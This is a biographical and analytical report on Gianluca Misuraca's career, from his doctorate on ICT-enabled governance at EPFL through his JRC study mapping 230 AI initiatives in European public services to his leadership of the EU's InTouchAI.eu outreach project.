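# Gianluca Misuraca: from e-governance research to European AI policy

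## Early career and the doctorate on e-governance at EPFL

Gianluca Misuraca is an Italian researcher and adviser on digital government, public authorities' use of digital technology. He studied economics in Rome and worked as a consultant and then for the United Nations. He took a doctorate at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne (EPFL) and spent about eleven years at the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's in-house science service. Since 2020 he has worked mainly on artificial intelligence, promoting the European Union's approach to it abroad and training public officials to use it.

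Misuraca supplied most of the biographical sources about him, including his CV and conference profiles. This report uses them for his posts and dates, but bases claims about what he achieved in them on publications, project documents and evaluations where these exist. The dates below come from his *Curriculum Vitae Gianluca Carlo Misuraca*, signed in May 2024, except for the last two rows, which come from ICEGOV's 2026 conference profile, *Gianluca Misuraca*.

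| Period | Post |
|---|---|
| October 1997 – February 1998 | Trainee, European Commission |
| March 1998 – December 2001 | Consultant on public administration, Ernst & Young, Italy |
| February 2002 – January 2004 | Associate expert, UN Department of Economic and Social Affairs (UNDESA) |
| February 2004 – January 2005 | Adviser to the director general, African Training and Research Centre in Administration for Development (CAFRAD) |
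| February 2005 – August 2006 | Coordinator, LOG-IN Africa research network |
| September 2005 – January 2009 | Managing director, executive master in e-governance, EPFL |
| February 2009 – March 2014 | Scientific officer, JRC |
| March – August 2014 | Independent consultant |
| September 2014 – August 2020 | Scientific officer, JRC |
| September 2020 – December 2023 | Team leader, InTouchAI.eu, an EU outreach project on AI |
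| From January 2021 | Founder and vice-president, Inspiring Futures, a consultancy |
| From September 2021 | Executive director, AI4Gov, a master's on AI in public services (a former post by 2026) |
| From June 2023 | Team leader, Digital Partnerships in Action, an EU project with Japan, Singapore and South Korea |
| From January 2025 | Scientific director, AI4Gov-X, a larger training programme |
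| 2026 | Department of Design, Politecnico di Milano |

The ICEGOV profile lists Misuraca at the JRC continuously from 2009 to 2020, but his CV shows a five-month gap in 2014.

### From administrative reform to e-governance

Misuraca came to e-governance through administrative reform. At Ernst & Young he advised Italian administrations on reform and on managing investments that the EU co-financed. From 2002 he worked on public administration in Africa, first for UNDESA and then at CAFRAD, a training and research centre for African public administration.

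Governments in those years talked mostly about e-government. They built portals, authorised digital signatures, issued electronic health cards and tried out electronic voting. Services became easier to reach and fines were processed faster, but the state kept doing the same things. In their *Introduction* to a 2012 book they edited on e-governance, Finger and Sultana argued that technology could do much more because the state itself was changing. It now shared power with companies and non-governmental organisations. Public responsibilities were moving up to the EU and down to regions and towns, and service delivery, regulation and policy-making were being split among different bodies. Information and communication technologies (ICTs) could connect all these actors, and using them this way was called e-governance. Finger and Sultana judged that practice lagged well behind, with ICTs used mainly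 to deliver services, starting to be used in policy-making through citizen participation, and barely used in regulation.

Misuraca's definition is close to theirs. In *Renouveler la gouvernance à l'ère du numérique* ("Renewing governance in the digital age"), Misuraca (2012) defines governance as the process of making and carrying out decisions, under some form of control and evaluation. E-governance is the part of this process that ICTs support, namely designing policy, deciding, coordinating, arbitrating, networking and regulating. An online tax form would fall under e-government, while a system that lets residents alter a town plan would fall under e-governance. He concedes, however, that the two notions overlap and that neither has matured.

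He also traces e-governance to field experience in developing countries, with the e-Africa initiative of 2002 as a pioneer, whereas the e-government debate belonged largely to industrialised ones. He was at UNDESA that year, so this is something of an insider's history, though he reports that the leap many academics had predicted for developing countries never came and that costly pilot projects often had little success.

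LOG-IN Africa, the Local Governance and ICTs Research Network for Africa, studied what progress African countries had made in local e-governance, what the results were, and which practices were worth copying. It began in 2005, according to *Sharon Dawes Keynotes LOG-IN Africa Conference in Cairo, Egypt* (2008), a notice from CTG, a research centre in Albany, New York. Misuraca coordinated the network for its first year and a half on behalf of the International Development Research Centre, a Canadian funder. His CV lists ten countries in the network: Egypt, Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Mauritius, Morocco, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa and Uganda. By 2008 Ghana was no longer listed, and Tim Waema of the University of Nairobi led the work.

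Unlike most of Misuraca's early posts, his work on the LOG_IN Africa network can be set against an evaluation of the project. Odhiambo (2008), in *Evaluation of LOG_IN Africa Project*, found that the network had been set up as planned and that its research design was sound. The design called for a common method so that findings could be compared across countries, but not all the country teams followed it, which made comparison harder. The studies also revealed more about the internal workings of government than about citizens' lives, and most had no worked-out way of influencing policy. Odhiambo had about six weeks and visited three countries. In notes left in the text, someone apparently close to the project objects that no country could have covered every theme. Misuraca had left more than two years earlier, so the findings reflect on the network and hardly on him. But the problem they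 describe, how to compare the effects of ICTs on governance across places that differ in almost everything else, became the subject of his doctorate.

### Three ties to EPFL

Misuraca had three connections with EPFL, which short biographies tend to merge. He was first a student on its executive master in electronic governance, from December 2004 to December 2005. He began managing the same programme in September 2005, about three months before his own studies ended, and stayed in the post until January 2009. His doctorate, in management of technology and economics of innovation, ran from October 2008 to November 2012.

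The master's was a travelling course for working executives from government, business and non-governmental organisations. Participants met for five two-week modules over a year, did assignments in between and defended a 60-page thesis three months after the last module. Hosts over the years included universities in Mexico, Beijing, Tokyo, Syracuse and Rwanda, and the e-Governance Academy in Estonia. A grant from the Swiss development agency got the programme started. Finger and Sultana count five editions and 90 alumni. Their book also supports Misuraca's CV. They describe its authors as ten participants, one manager and one professor, and Misuraca, who wrote one of the twelve chapters, must be the manager.

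Misuraca joined the JRC three and a half months into his doctorate and completed the rest during his first years there. This affects how one reads the thesis, because a good part of its evidence came from Commission research he did for his job. The main paper on European cities lists both affiliations under his name and includes a disclaimer that the views are not the Commission's.

### The thesis and its framework

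Misuraca's thesis, *Assessing ICT-enabled Innovation for Governance and Policy Making*, examines which "value drivers and indicators" to use in judging what such innovations could do for governance. Value drivers are the kinds of benefit an innovation is meant to bring, and indicators are observable signs of whether those benefits have arrived. Misuraca took up the question because, as he explains in the abstract, it was unclear whether new uses of ICT were changing how governments decide and act or were marginal variations within a general spread of technology, with no clear effect on anyone's needs.

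Misuraca studied three areas where he thought the change could be disruptive: mobile technology, social computing (then the term for social networks and other platforms with user-supplied content) and city governance. In each, he mapped current practice and considered where it might lead by 2030. He also surveyed European cities and tried out his assessment framework on four city case studies, but no comparable test for mobile technology or social computing appears in the abstract.

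The standard behind the framework is public value, the benefit that a public service creates for citizens and society, as distinct from savings or output alone. Misuraca takes the idea from the management scholar Mark Moore, who in 1995 described it as the value that government creates through services, laws, regulations and other actions. On its own this is too broad to assess, and the framework divides it among three value drivers:

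- **Performance** covers efficiency and effectiveness in the use of resources, and indirectly responsiveness, by which he means serving all citizens in a standard and predictable way.
- **Openness** covers access to information, transparency about how a case is moving through the office, and accountability, which requires standards against which to compare the people who provide the service. It also includes a leaning towards consensus.
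- **Inclusion** covers equal benefit for minorities and disadvantaged groups, and the impartial application of the rules.

Several of these items (accountability, the rule of law, equity) are UN goals of good governance that LOG-IN Africa had already used. The framework places the drivers within a set of conditions that influence any result: administrative traditions, the social and economic make-up of the place, and its model of governance.

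An assessor of an online system for building permits, for example, would look at the time and cost per permit, whether applicants can follow their file and know what standards officials must meet, and whether people with poor digital skills fare as well as other applicants. A city might issue permits quickly and cheaply but serve people with poor digital skills badly. The framework would show this, while a measure of savings would not. However, the framework does not weight the three criteria, so it cannot be used to determine whether the city is better governed overall.

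### The survey of European cities

The Institute for Prospective Technological Studies, the JRC's institute in Seville, ran the city survey online with EUROCITIES, a network of major European cities, from 15 November to 31 December 2009. The researchers wanted to know which areas of city policy ICTs affected most, and what changes in governance followed. *Assessing emerging ICT-enabled governance models in European cities*, by Misuraca, Ferro and Caroleo, reported the first results, which Misuraca and colleagues presented in Lausanne at the 2010 conference on electronic government.

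Their definition of "ICT-enabled governance" has three parts: simpler and better internal administration, easier dealings between government and citizens that allow participation and monitoring, and inclusion with equal opportunity for all. These correspond closely to performance, openness and inclusion. The questionnaire divided governance into functions and policy areas, and asked respondents where they saw change and how large it was. It did not ask cities to score themselves on performance, openness and inclusion.

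Sixty-two cities answered the questionnaire. They were in Croatia, Switzerland and 25 of the 27 countries then in the EU, and 44 had more than 200,000 inhabitants. City government officials filled in 25 of the questionnaires, researchers 16, and policy or technical advisers 12. Only two came from mayors, city managers or their representatives.

About 65% of respondents thought that ICTs were changing governance significantly and another 11% very significantly, while 24% saw a limited effect. When asked which functions had changed, respondents named service delivery in 46% of responses, decision-making in 34% and the legal and regulatory framework in 20%. The policy areas most affected were information and communication, economic development, energy and environment, and healthcare. Nobody put social inclusion first, though about 60% gave it as a second choice. Employment came last, perhaps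 only because cities in many countries do not run employment policy, as Misuraca and colleagues point out.

In 75% of cases, the change was to the ICT infrastructure and the "participation toolbox", the means by which citizens can take part. Organisational and administrative procedures accounted for 14%, networking and partnerships with private firms for 6%, support for companies for 3%, and the legal framework and the roles of those involved for 1%. If governance means who decides and under what rules, most of the recorded change was in the tools rather than in governance itself. This fits poorly with the paper's conclusion that new models of governance were emerging. When asked whether they were, 15% of respondents said clearly yes, 45% said to some extent, and 36% did not know, mostly because they thought it too early to judge.

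Answers also varied by region. In northern Europe 95% saw a significant or very significant impact, while the effect seemed weaker in the Mediterranean countries and the east. The authors attribute this to administrative traditions and conclude that indicators should take them into account. If a city introduces a system that saves staff time, its labour contracts and negotiations with unions determine whether it can turn the hours into savings or move people to the front desk. A strict indicator of staff costs would therefore rate two cities differently for reasons unrelated to the technology. An indicator of how many services different authorities share would likewise favour centralised states over federal ones. The framework's outer conditions are useful here because they help separate the effects of the technology from those of labour law.

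A cluster analysis then sorted the cities into five groups, four of them with a recognisable character. In one, ICTs had a very significant effect, especially on decision-making. Two others showed a significant effect on service delivery, one mainly in economic development and the other in information and communication. The fourth showed little effect outside urban planning, tourism and culture. The authors used the clusters to choose cities for closer study and did not present them as a finished typology.

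Roughly one in seven of Europe's 446 cities with 100,000 people or more answered the survey, a little over two per country, and those that did presumably had some interest in the subject. The paper calls the sample highly representative because it covers about 93% of the EU, but that figure is the share of member states with at least one reply. The regional percentages rest on very few replies each, and the two given for central Europe, 63% significant and 47% not very significant, add up to more than 100%. Most importantly, the survey recorded opinions about the size of a change, so a respondent who reported a "very significant" impact was not necessarily saying that governance had improved. The authors describe the results as preliminary and promise a measurement framework for the next phase, but they also suggest that the sample may already support conclusions for the EU as a whole, which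 seems too strong.

In May 2011, *Exploring Emerging ICT-enabled Governance Models in European Cities* (Misuraca, Reid and Deakin, 2011) set the project's consolidated findings within the framework. By then the project had completed case studies in Barcelona, Berlin, Manchester and Tallinn, probably the four on which the thesis tests its framework. Molinari's account of the expert meeting that discussed them, *Exploring the Governance-ICT nexus at City level in Europe* (2011), is favourable, with some pointed criticism. He thought the study was probably the first systematic attempt in Europe to assess how ICTs affect the governance of larger cities. He liked the simplicity of the three drivers and approved of the decision not to treat them as stages through which every city must pass. But he found that quantifying the effects remained hard, "if possible at all", and that the study offered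 nothing on smaller or peripheral towns. He also noted that no one had asked citizens whether performance, openness and inclusion were what they valued, and recommended doing so in the next round.

Later papers developed the framework but did not fully close these gaps. *A Multi‑Level Framework for ICT‑Enabled Governance* (2011) approached openness through interoperability, the capacity of different administrations' systems to work together. Interoperability is organisational and semantic as well as technical, because two offices must agree on who does what and on what a given entry means before a shared connection is of much use. The paper found that the available project results dealt mainly with the technical side. *Managing E-Governance*, a chapter Misuraca wrote with Gianluigi Viscusi, returned to Barcelona and Tallinn and applied all three drivers to open government and smart-city projects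 there.

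## Research at the Joint Research Centre and the first AI Watch inventory

Misuraca worked at the JRC in Seville on two contracts between 2009 and 2020. The JRC supplies the Commission's policy departments with evidence but makes no law, and the Commission is free to ignore its findings. A scientist there agrees on a question with the department that needs the answer, collects data, supervises outside researchers, brings national officials together to discuss drafts, and writes the report.

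Misuraca began with the study of European cities. He then examined whether spending on e-government had produced the benefits that governments expected, and how to evaluate social innovation that relies on ICTs, meaning new ways of meeting social needs that use digital technology. He turned to AI in 2019. Evidence about effects was scarce throughout. Misuraca and van Noordt (2020) recall in *Artificial Intelligence in public services* that a 2019 JRC study had concluded that "hopes and dreams" guided most digital transformation in the public sector.

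Their July 2020 report came out of AI Watch, the service that the Commission launched in December 2018 to monitor the development, uptake and impact of AI in Europe. The JRC ran it with DG CONNECT, the Commission's department for digital policy. Paul Desruelle led AI Watch, and Misuraca was its task leader on AI for the public sector. Colin van Noordt, a doctoral researcher at Tallinn University of Technology, worked with Misuraca as an external expert. Misuraca left the JRC soon after publication. He presented the findings at an online workshop on 29 September 2020. *Artificial Intelligence for the public sector* (van Noordt and Pignatelli, 2020) lists him there only as the report's author, with no JRC post, which fits the end date in his CV.

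### Building the inventory

Nobody had yet counted the uses of AI in European public services, and there was no agreement on what to count. Misuraca and van Noordt limited their inventory to "narrow" AI, meaning systems that carry out particular tasks that would otherwise need human intelligence. In practice, they included any system an administration regarded as AI, from neural networks to fixed scoring rules.

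Between May 2019 and February 2020, the researchers searched policy documents, consultancy reports, datasets and public websites. Representatives of the member states checked the resulting list and sent in more cases, bringing the total to about 400 initiatives. The researchers then removed research projects with no prospect of use in a public service and any project that might never have run or might have stopped, which left 230.

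Several of the 230 cases that passed the screening were still pilots or proofs of concept, as Misuraca and van Noordt acknowledge, and a few had already ended. Yet elsewhere they refer to the whole set as AI "currently in use", which overstates what they found.

They sorted each initiative by type of AI, function of government (using a United Nations classification), the task it performed, how far it changed the organisation, and the main value it pursued. The values were performance, openness and inclusion, the three value drivers of Misuraca's thesis.

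Alongside the inventory, the team sent governments a questionnaire in January 2020, which 18 countries answered. It also wrote up eight cases at greater length and reviewed the 13 national AI strategies that governments had published in English by the end of February 2020. That month, almost 60 people, including officials from about 20 member states, discussed the early results at a workshop in Brussels that designers from Politecnico di Milano helped to run.

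### What the researchers found

The 230 initiatives came from the 28 countries that belonged to the EU in 2019, plus Norway and Switzerland. National bodies ran 132 of them, local authorities 70 and regional ones 23, while five were cross-border. The counts by type below come from the report's main table, which adds up to 230. Some figures in the report's text are slightly lower.

| Type of AI | Initiatives | Example |
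|---|---|---|
| Chatbots, digital assistants and recommendation systems | 52 | UNA, which answers questions about registering a company in Latvia |
| Predictive analytics, simulation and data visualisation | 37 | Burglary forecasts for the Zurich city police |
| Computer vision and identity recognition | 29 | Satellite checks on mowing in Estonia |
| Expert and rule-based systems, algorithmic decision-making | 29 | Allocation of nursery places in Warsaw |
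| Language processing and text mining | 19 | Analysis of tweets about residents' concerns in Dublin |
| Other machine learning | 17 | Support for people receiving social services at home in Czechia |
| Robotics, process automation and automated vehicles | 16 | Self-driving snowploughs at a Norwegian airport |
| Knowledge management | 12 | Search for semantic data within the Slovak government |
| Security analytics | 11 | Malware analysis at Norway's security authority |
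| Audio processing | 8 | Detection of possible cardiac arrest in Danish emergency calls |

General public services accounted for 76 initiatives, health for 41 and economic affairs for 40. In 87 cases the AI helped deliver services or communicate with the public, and in 47 it helped enforce rules, for instance by choosing whom to inspect. Only 12 dealt with granting benefits or rights. Misuraca and van Noordt suggest that agencies were reluctant to hand such decisions to a machine.

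In most cases (127), AI was added to an existing service with little or no change in how the organisation worked. Another 58 initiatives altered staff tasks or procedures, 42 made a new kind of service possible, and three accompanied a wider reform of governance. Performance was the main aim of 157 initiatives, inclusion of 49 and openness of 24. The researchers inferred these aims from project descriptions, so the figures reflect what administrations said they wanted rather than the results for citizens.

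One of the more developed entries describes SATIKAS, an Estonian system that detects whether fields have been mown. Farmers who receive certain agricultural subsidies must mow or graze their grassland, but many did not comply, and inspectors could visit only 5–6% of cases. SATIKAS uses a neural network to analyse images from the EU's Copernicus satellites, together with field boundaries, weather data and past inspection records. It began as a research project with Tartu Observatory in 2011, and the agricultural registry has used it since 2018. Some staff at first feared a "Big Brother" state or the loss of their jobs. Pilots and training won most of them over, and the training stressed that the system makes mistakes and that inspectors still need to use their own judgement. The case study gives no error rate, however, and lists better compliance by farmers only as an expected effect.

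Warsaw's nursery system is much simpler. Parents enter data when they register a child, an algorithm turns the data into a score, and the system assigns the child to a nursery. As described, this doesn't require machine learning. The case is in the inventory because rule-based systems counted as AI, and it is one of the 12 cases that decide on a benefit or right. It counts the same as a chatbot in the total, although a family that fails to get a place has more at stake than someone who gets a poor answer from a chatbot.

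Governments also described in the questionnaire how they were encouraging such projects. Twelve of the 18 had set money aside for AI in government, often between €5 million and €10 million. Thirteen had at least one unit working on AI in the public sector, but only seven trained their civil servants in it, each with a training budget of less than €500,000. The answers were self-reported, and Misuraca and van Noordt warn of bias.

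The researchers checked each of the 13 strategies for 17 kinds of action. Ten included promises of better access to public data and ten included promises of pilot projects, but only four included funding for AI projects in government. Using an old distinction between sticks (regulation), carrots (money) and sermons (persuasion and training), Misuraca and van Noordt conclude that European governments preferred sermons. The method suits a first comparison, but it gives a vague promise the same weight as a funded programme.

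### What the counts can support

The inventory has 19 initiatives from the Netherlands, 18 from Portugal, 16 from Denmark and 14 from Estonia, but only five from Germany. It would be easy to conclude that Germany was far behind. Misuraca and van Noordt say plainly that the sample is not representative, and give three reasons why their search missed projects:

- **Language.** They could miss projects described only in documents that were not in English.
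- **Definition.** Some administrations wrote of "data science" or used other general terms where a neighbour would have written "AI".
- **Coverage.** A government's own list of projects might be incomplete, and some governments had no list.

Each of these affects some countries more than others. When they checked the national strategies, the researchers could also read versions in languages including Danish, Dutch, French, Italian and Spanish. They do not name German, which may partly explain the low German figure, but language cannot explain why Portugal came second. The later history of the database is better evidence that a country's total depends heavily on who has been keeping records there. The Netherlands also came first in the second AI Watch study, and in *European Landscape on the Use of Artificial Intelligence by the Public Sector*, Tangi, van Noordt and colleagues (2022) attribute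 this mainly to a Dutch national repository of cases. Italy, which had nine cases in 2020, rose to second place after an observatory at Politecnico di Milano began contributing.

Misuraca and van Noordt do not always follow their own warning. They name Spain and Latvia as the countries most aligned with disruptive change, based on seven and six cases. The Netherlands, Portugal, Denmark and Estonia account for 67 of the 230 initiatives, or 29%, but the conclusions describe this as a majority.

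The breakdown by type is open to similar doubts. A chatbot on a public website is easier to find than a program that sorts files inside a ministry, which may explain part of the chatbots' lead. The categories also overlap, and two of the eight detailed cases change category within the report. Tengai, a robot that interviews job applicants for a Swedish municipality, appears under both predictive analytics and robotics. VeriPol, a Spanish police program that looks for false crime reports, appears under both language processing and robotics. The researchers call the classification a heuristic tool.

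None of this matters much to someone using the inventory as a catalogue. It showed that public bodies in all 30 countries had at least tried AI, for a wide range of purposes. An official considering a system for farm inspections could learn that Estonia had one and whom to ask. In the questionnaire, governments had asked AI Watch above all for a place to share cases and learn from each other. Researchers could use the inventory to find cases to study in depth, which is the only way to find out whether a system worked.

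### Governance "with and of" AI

Misuraca and van Noordt organise their argument around governance "with and of" AI. Government regulates AI (governance *of*) and also uses it to run services and make policy (governance *with*). They thought politicians and academics paid far too much attention to regulation. A literature review they cite found that only 59 of 1,438 articles on AI published between 2000 and 2019 dealt with the public sector. Government's two roles can conflict, since a state that must protect citizens from harmful algorithms is also tempted to use algorithms to save money.

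Misuraca and van Noordt conclude that governments should not assume AI will have a positive impact. Developers usually test a system's accuracy under controlled conditions, and these tests reveal little about what happens once officials start to use it. Two of the detailed cases support this caution. In Poland, labour offices used a program that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Clerks were supposed to have the final say, but they questioned fewer than one in 100 of its decisions, partly because they lacked time and partly because they feared their superiors. The government dismantled the system in June 2019, after the Constitutional Tribunal ruled against it. In the Netherlands, SyRI combined data on taxes, health insurance, residence and education to flag addresses with a higher risk of welfare fraud. Several local projects that used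 it found no new fraud, and in early 2020 a court held that it violated the right to private life. These two failures are enough to justify caution, but too few to estimate how often such systems fail.

They argue that governments should treat AI governance as an extension of their existing rules on data protection, competition and consumer rights. The argument draws on a study by Maciej Kuziemski, a research fellow at Harvard, which Misuraca supervised. In this view, describing AI as exceptional leads governments to publish new ethical guidelines and neglect existing law, when the real difficulty is enforcing that law quickly enough. The questionnaire offered some support, as none of the 18 governments had passed a law on AI in the public sector in the previous five years and most planned to revise existing laws instead. But these plans could not show that the existing laws were adequate.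 The Commission soon took another course, proposing the Artificial Intelligence Act in April 2021 as a separate regulation for AI with obligations that depend on the level of risk.

They also recommend that governments use "innovative procurement" to speed up adoption. Ordinary public purchasing suits a finished product that the buyer can specify in advance, but an AI system usually needs the buyer's data and repeated adjustment, so buyer and supplier have to work together during development. Simpler procedures would also allow small firms to compete. Only three of the 18 governments had guidelines for buying AI. The report does not compare projects bought in different ways, so the recommendation is plausible but untested. It is also in some tension with the warnings about impact, because buying AI faster is useful only if someone can tell which systems are worth buying.

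The proposed impact framework was meant to meet that need. It starts from the idea that AI has no impact on its own. Adoption makes organisational change possible, and that change may then improve administration, services or social conditions, or do unintended harm. How far the change goes depends on digital infrastructure, the organisation's resources and the digital maturity of government and society. An assessor would judge the results by four components of public value: whether outcomes improve, whether people trust the organisation and regard it as legitimate, how good the service is, and how efficiently the organisation provides it. The framework names trust explicitly, whereas none of the three drivers in the thesis was devoted to it. This is useful because a system may be lawful on paper and promise savings but still lose public consent, as SyRI illustrates.

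Misuraca and van Noordt planned to test the framework with at least 30 completed questionnaires and ten in-depth case studies, and the Dutch research organisation TNO was helping to develop the model. In 2020 the framework was still a proposal. When Tangi and colleagues reviewed AI Watch's work on the public sector two years later, they listed inventories, strategy reviews, workshop reports and recommendations, but no test of the framework.

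### The successor databases

Misuraca and van Noordt published the results again in *Artificial intelligence for the public sector* (van Noordt and Misuraca, 2022), an article in the journal *Government Information Quarterly*. The article added the mapping to the scholarly literature on digital government, where they had found so little about AI.

The work at the JRC continued without Misuraca. Van Noordt also co-wrote the second AI Watch study, which built on the first inventory's 230 cases and reached 686 by the end of 2021. Tangi and colleagues added information that the first inventory lacked, above all on the stage each project had reached. Of the systems, 38% were in daily use, 30% were pilots or experiments, 25% were in development, 3% were planned and 4% were no longer in use.

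The rise from 230 to 686 cases does not show that use tripled, because the two studies collected cases differently. In 2020 the researchers tried to remove immature projects, whereas the second study included planned and unfinished ones. It also drew on almost two more years of searching and on new sources, such as the Dutch repository. Tangi and colleagues take the larger number as a sign of both wider use and greater attention to the subject. Use probably grew, but the totals cannot separate wider use from greater attention. The types of AI cannot be compared across the studies either, because the second allowed several labels for each case. Machine learning applied to 58% of cases in 2022, while in 2020 it was a leftover category with 17 entries.

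The AI Watch list closed at the end of 2021. The notes to the Joint Research Centre's *Selected AI cases in the public sector* (2021) repeat that the inventory is incomplete and direct users to its successor, Public Sector Tech Watch, which the JRC runs with the Commission's informatics department. The Joint Research Centre's *Public Sector Tech Watch latest dataset of selected cases* (2023) also covers blockchain and other emerging technologies, so its total is not a count of AI projects. The dataset keeps growing as the team and outside contributors add cases, including older ones that earlier searches missed.

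The Commission has since shifted its focus from mapping AI to promoting it. In October 2025 it adopted the Apply AI strategy to speed up adoption across Europe, with public administration as one of the main fields. The Joint Research Centre's *Advancing AI adoption in EU public administrations* (2026) advises administrations to use AI where it creates public value, to assess real needs beforehand and to keep monitoring impact and risks. Misuraca and van Noordt had recommended much the same in 2020. Public value was a familiar idea in the field long before that, so the resemblance alone does not show that their report was the source.

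## Leading InTouchAI.eu, the EU's outreach project on AI

Misuraca's contract at the JRC ended on 31 August 2020, and according to his CV, he began leading InTouchAI.eu the next day. InTouchAI.eu, short for International Outreach for human-centric Artificial Intelligence, was an EU-funded project to promote the EU's approach to AI in other countries. Misuraca now worked for the Commission from outside, on a contract that it had awarded to private firms. He had collected evidence for policymakers at the JRC, but his new work was to help present abroad a policy that the Commission had already chosen.

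This put him in a slightly awkward position, because he and van Noordt had advised against treating AI as exceptional, and his job soon included explaining the AI Act to foreign audiences.

In January 2021, four months into the project, he founded Inspiring Futures, a consultancy registered in Switzerland with operations in Spain. It offers public and private clients research, training, technology assessment and foresight, which means working through several possible futures to plan for them. IDLO's *Speaker Bio*, a 2023 profile from the International Development Law Organization, lists him as the firm's vice-president for international relations and technology diplomacy. Biographies tend to mention the firm and InTouchAI.eu together, but this doesn't show that the firm ran the project. The project predates the firm, and neither of the two contractors that describe the project mentions Inspiring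 Futures.

In the years he led the project, Misuraca also held a research post at Danube University Krems, advised the think tank Re-Imagine Europa on AI and digital governance, served as rapporteur of a UN expert group on digital government, and directed the AI4Gov master's. His CV does not show how he divided his time.

### The contract and the team leader's role

InTouchAI.eu ran on a service contract, under which the Commission decided what it needed and bought research, expert advice and help with events. With a grant, it would instead have helped to pay for a project that an organisation had proposed. The Service for Foreign Policy Instruments (FPI), the Commission department that funds EU foreign policy projects, paid for the contract, and the team worked for both the FPI and DG CONNECT.

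GFA Consulting Group's *International alliance for a human-centric approach to Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in the German firm's project list, lists the project's value as €2,497,100 and its dates as 2020–2024. That is roughly €620,000 a year, enough for a small team, some studies and a few international events. Misuraca's part ended in December 2023.

The contract number includes the letters PI, which probably stand for the Partnership Instrument, then one of the EU's funds for cooperation with non-EU countries. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision on the financing of the 2020 Partnership Instrument* (2020) lists promoting the Union's internal policies abroad among the fund's aims. None of the 15 actions in that year's programme is about AI, so the money for InTouchAI.eu may have come from another year's programme. One of the 15, a data protection project, is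 a close parallel. It was meant to bring other countries' rules closer to the EU's, partly so that European companies could compete on equal terms. An aviation project in the same programme had €12.5 million, five times the value of the AI contract.

A consortium of firms carried out the work. PwC describes itself as a consortium partner in *Support for International outreach for human-centric artificial intelligence initiative*, and GFA lists the contract among its projects. Neither firm says which company led the consortium.

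The public descriptions of the project also don't specify which decisions were Misuraca's to make as team leader. They show him announcing events, speaking for the project, moderating panels and contributing to its research, which was led by Gry Hasselbalch, a specialist in AI ethics. Commission officials presented EU policy at the larger events, and the Commission, as the customer, would normally have made the final decisions about the team's work. It is reasonable to credit Misuraca with running the project, but not with designing the policy it promoted.

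The contract gave the team three objectives: to help the EU lead global discussions on AI, to create conditions in which other countries would adopt suitable policies and standards, and to raise public awareness of AI's opportunities and risks. Talks with individual governments were to begin with Japan, Canada and Australia, with South Korea as a possible later partner. Progress on the second objective would be the test of whether outreach had worked, but it is also the hardest to trace to any one project.

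### Conferences and policy dialogues

The project launched publicly a year after Misuraca started, at a conference in Slovenia on 14 and 15 September 2021 that the European Commission organised with the Slovenian presidency of the EU Council. In *From Slovenia to EXPO Dubai*, a post on the Commission's website, Misuraca announced the next event, a two-day programme at the world exhibition in Dubai on 15 and 16 March 2022. The Italian pavilion would host a forum on the EU's vision of trustworthy AI, with panellists from industry, research and civil society. Two workshops would follow in the Spanish pavilion, one on health, moderated by Misuraca, and one on sustainability, moderated by Hasselbalch. Both were to present examples of AI systems under development in the EU.

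The project's experts built on the sustainability workshop's recommendations that November at COP27, the UN climate conference in Egypt, so the workshop did take place. The European Commission's *European Human-Centric Approaches to AI & Collaborations Shown at PPF & COP27* is the fullest record of that month. It describes the team's appearances at COP27 and at the Paris Peace Forum, an annual meeting on international cooperation. The forum had chosen InTouchAI.eu as one of 60 projects to showcase and gave it a booth.

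Lucilla Sioli, the Commission's director for AI and digital industry, made the most substantial contribution in Paris. She explained that the proposed AI Act regulated particular uses of AI, not the technology itself. Before putting a high-risk application on the market, a company would have to check its data quality, accuracy and provisions for human oversight, among other things. Companies would do much of this checking themselves and could show that they complied by following agreed technical standards. She added that the EU was discussing tools and measurements with its trading partners, and that these would affect the standards. This gives foreign governments a practical reason to take part in such talks, since their companies must meet the requirements to sell in Europe, whatever rules apply at home.

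At COP27 Misuraca moderated a panel in the Danish pavilion on whether the AI Act would encourage sustainable AI in Europe and beyond. The panel was also meant to consider how people elsewhere saw the European approach, but it was poorly suited to this because all five panellists were European.

The European Commission's account begins with the claim that the message reached "thousands" at the two events. The figures at the end add up to about 2,300, and more than half of those are views of the recorded roundtable at which Sioli spoke. Both COP27 figures, 90 views for one session and about 50 people in the room for the other, still have question marks after them. Views and attendance don't measure whether anyone changed their mind, and a few dozen well-placed officials would matter more than a large online audience, but the numbers are small for a project meant to raise public awareness.

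Less of the work on policy dialogues was public. In these dialogues, EU officials meet counterparts from another government to compare rules and look for common positions. Misuraca said in Paris that the team had supported Commission staff in talks with the United States, India and Japan, among others. Of these three, only Japan was among the first three partners GFA lists, so the project's scope had apparently widened. The team also did research and collected examples from Europe and elsewhere, so that both sides would know what the EU meant by human-centric AI and how it handled matters such as data protection. This work may have been the most useful part of the contract, but outsiders cannot judge it without seeing the briefings or hearing from the officials who used them.

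The last large event in Misuraca's time was the fourth assembly of the European AI Alliance, the Commission's forum for discussing AI policy with outsiders, in Madrid on 16 and 17 November 2023. PwC helped draft notes for the panels, briefed speakers, arranged interviews from India and Singapore and wrote the final report. The report says the Commission gained stronger relationships with India, Singapore and Mexico and a "clear political alliance" with Latin American countries. As evidence, it cites a joint statement, signed at the assembly, on bringing their AI policies closer together.

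That is a contractor's description of its own success, and it does not name the signatories or any commitments they made. The EU also had another channel to the same governments. *EU-LAC Digital Alliance* (2025), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), traces the EU's digital cooperation with Latin America and the Caribbean to a joint declaration of July 2023, four months before Madrid. The two sides were still meeting in July 2025, when about 115 people attended a dialogue on AI and online platforms in São Paulo. The Madrid event was only one step in this relationship, and the document does not mention InTouchAI.eu.

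### What "human-centric" means

For three years the team promoted a human-centric approach to AI. Governments and international bodies had made the term the foundation of many AI frameworks, but no work had set out what it meant, according to Carolina Aguerre and Gry Hasselbalch. They tried to define it in *The EU Human-Centric Approach to AI*, which DataEthics.eu published in November 2024, almost a year after Misuraca had stopped leading the project. The paper is based on a report for InTouchAI.eu and acknowledges "valuable input" from him.

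Aguerre and Hasselbalch find several connected meanings:

- **In law**, it means the AI Act, which weighs the benefits of AI against its risks to individuals and society.
- **In ethics**, it means keeping people responsible for what AI does. Systems should meet the seven requirements that the Commission's expert group drew up, among them human oversight, privacy, transparency and non-discrimination.
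- **In direction**, it means steering AI towards the good of humanity as a whole and putting human welfare before the economic success of an AI system.

They also give the approach a history, as a response to concerns about digital technology that EU rules have reflected since the 1990s.

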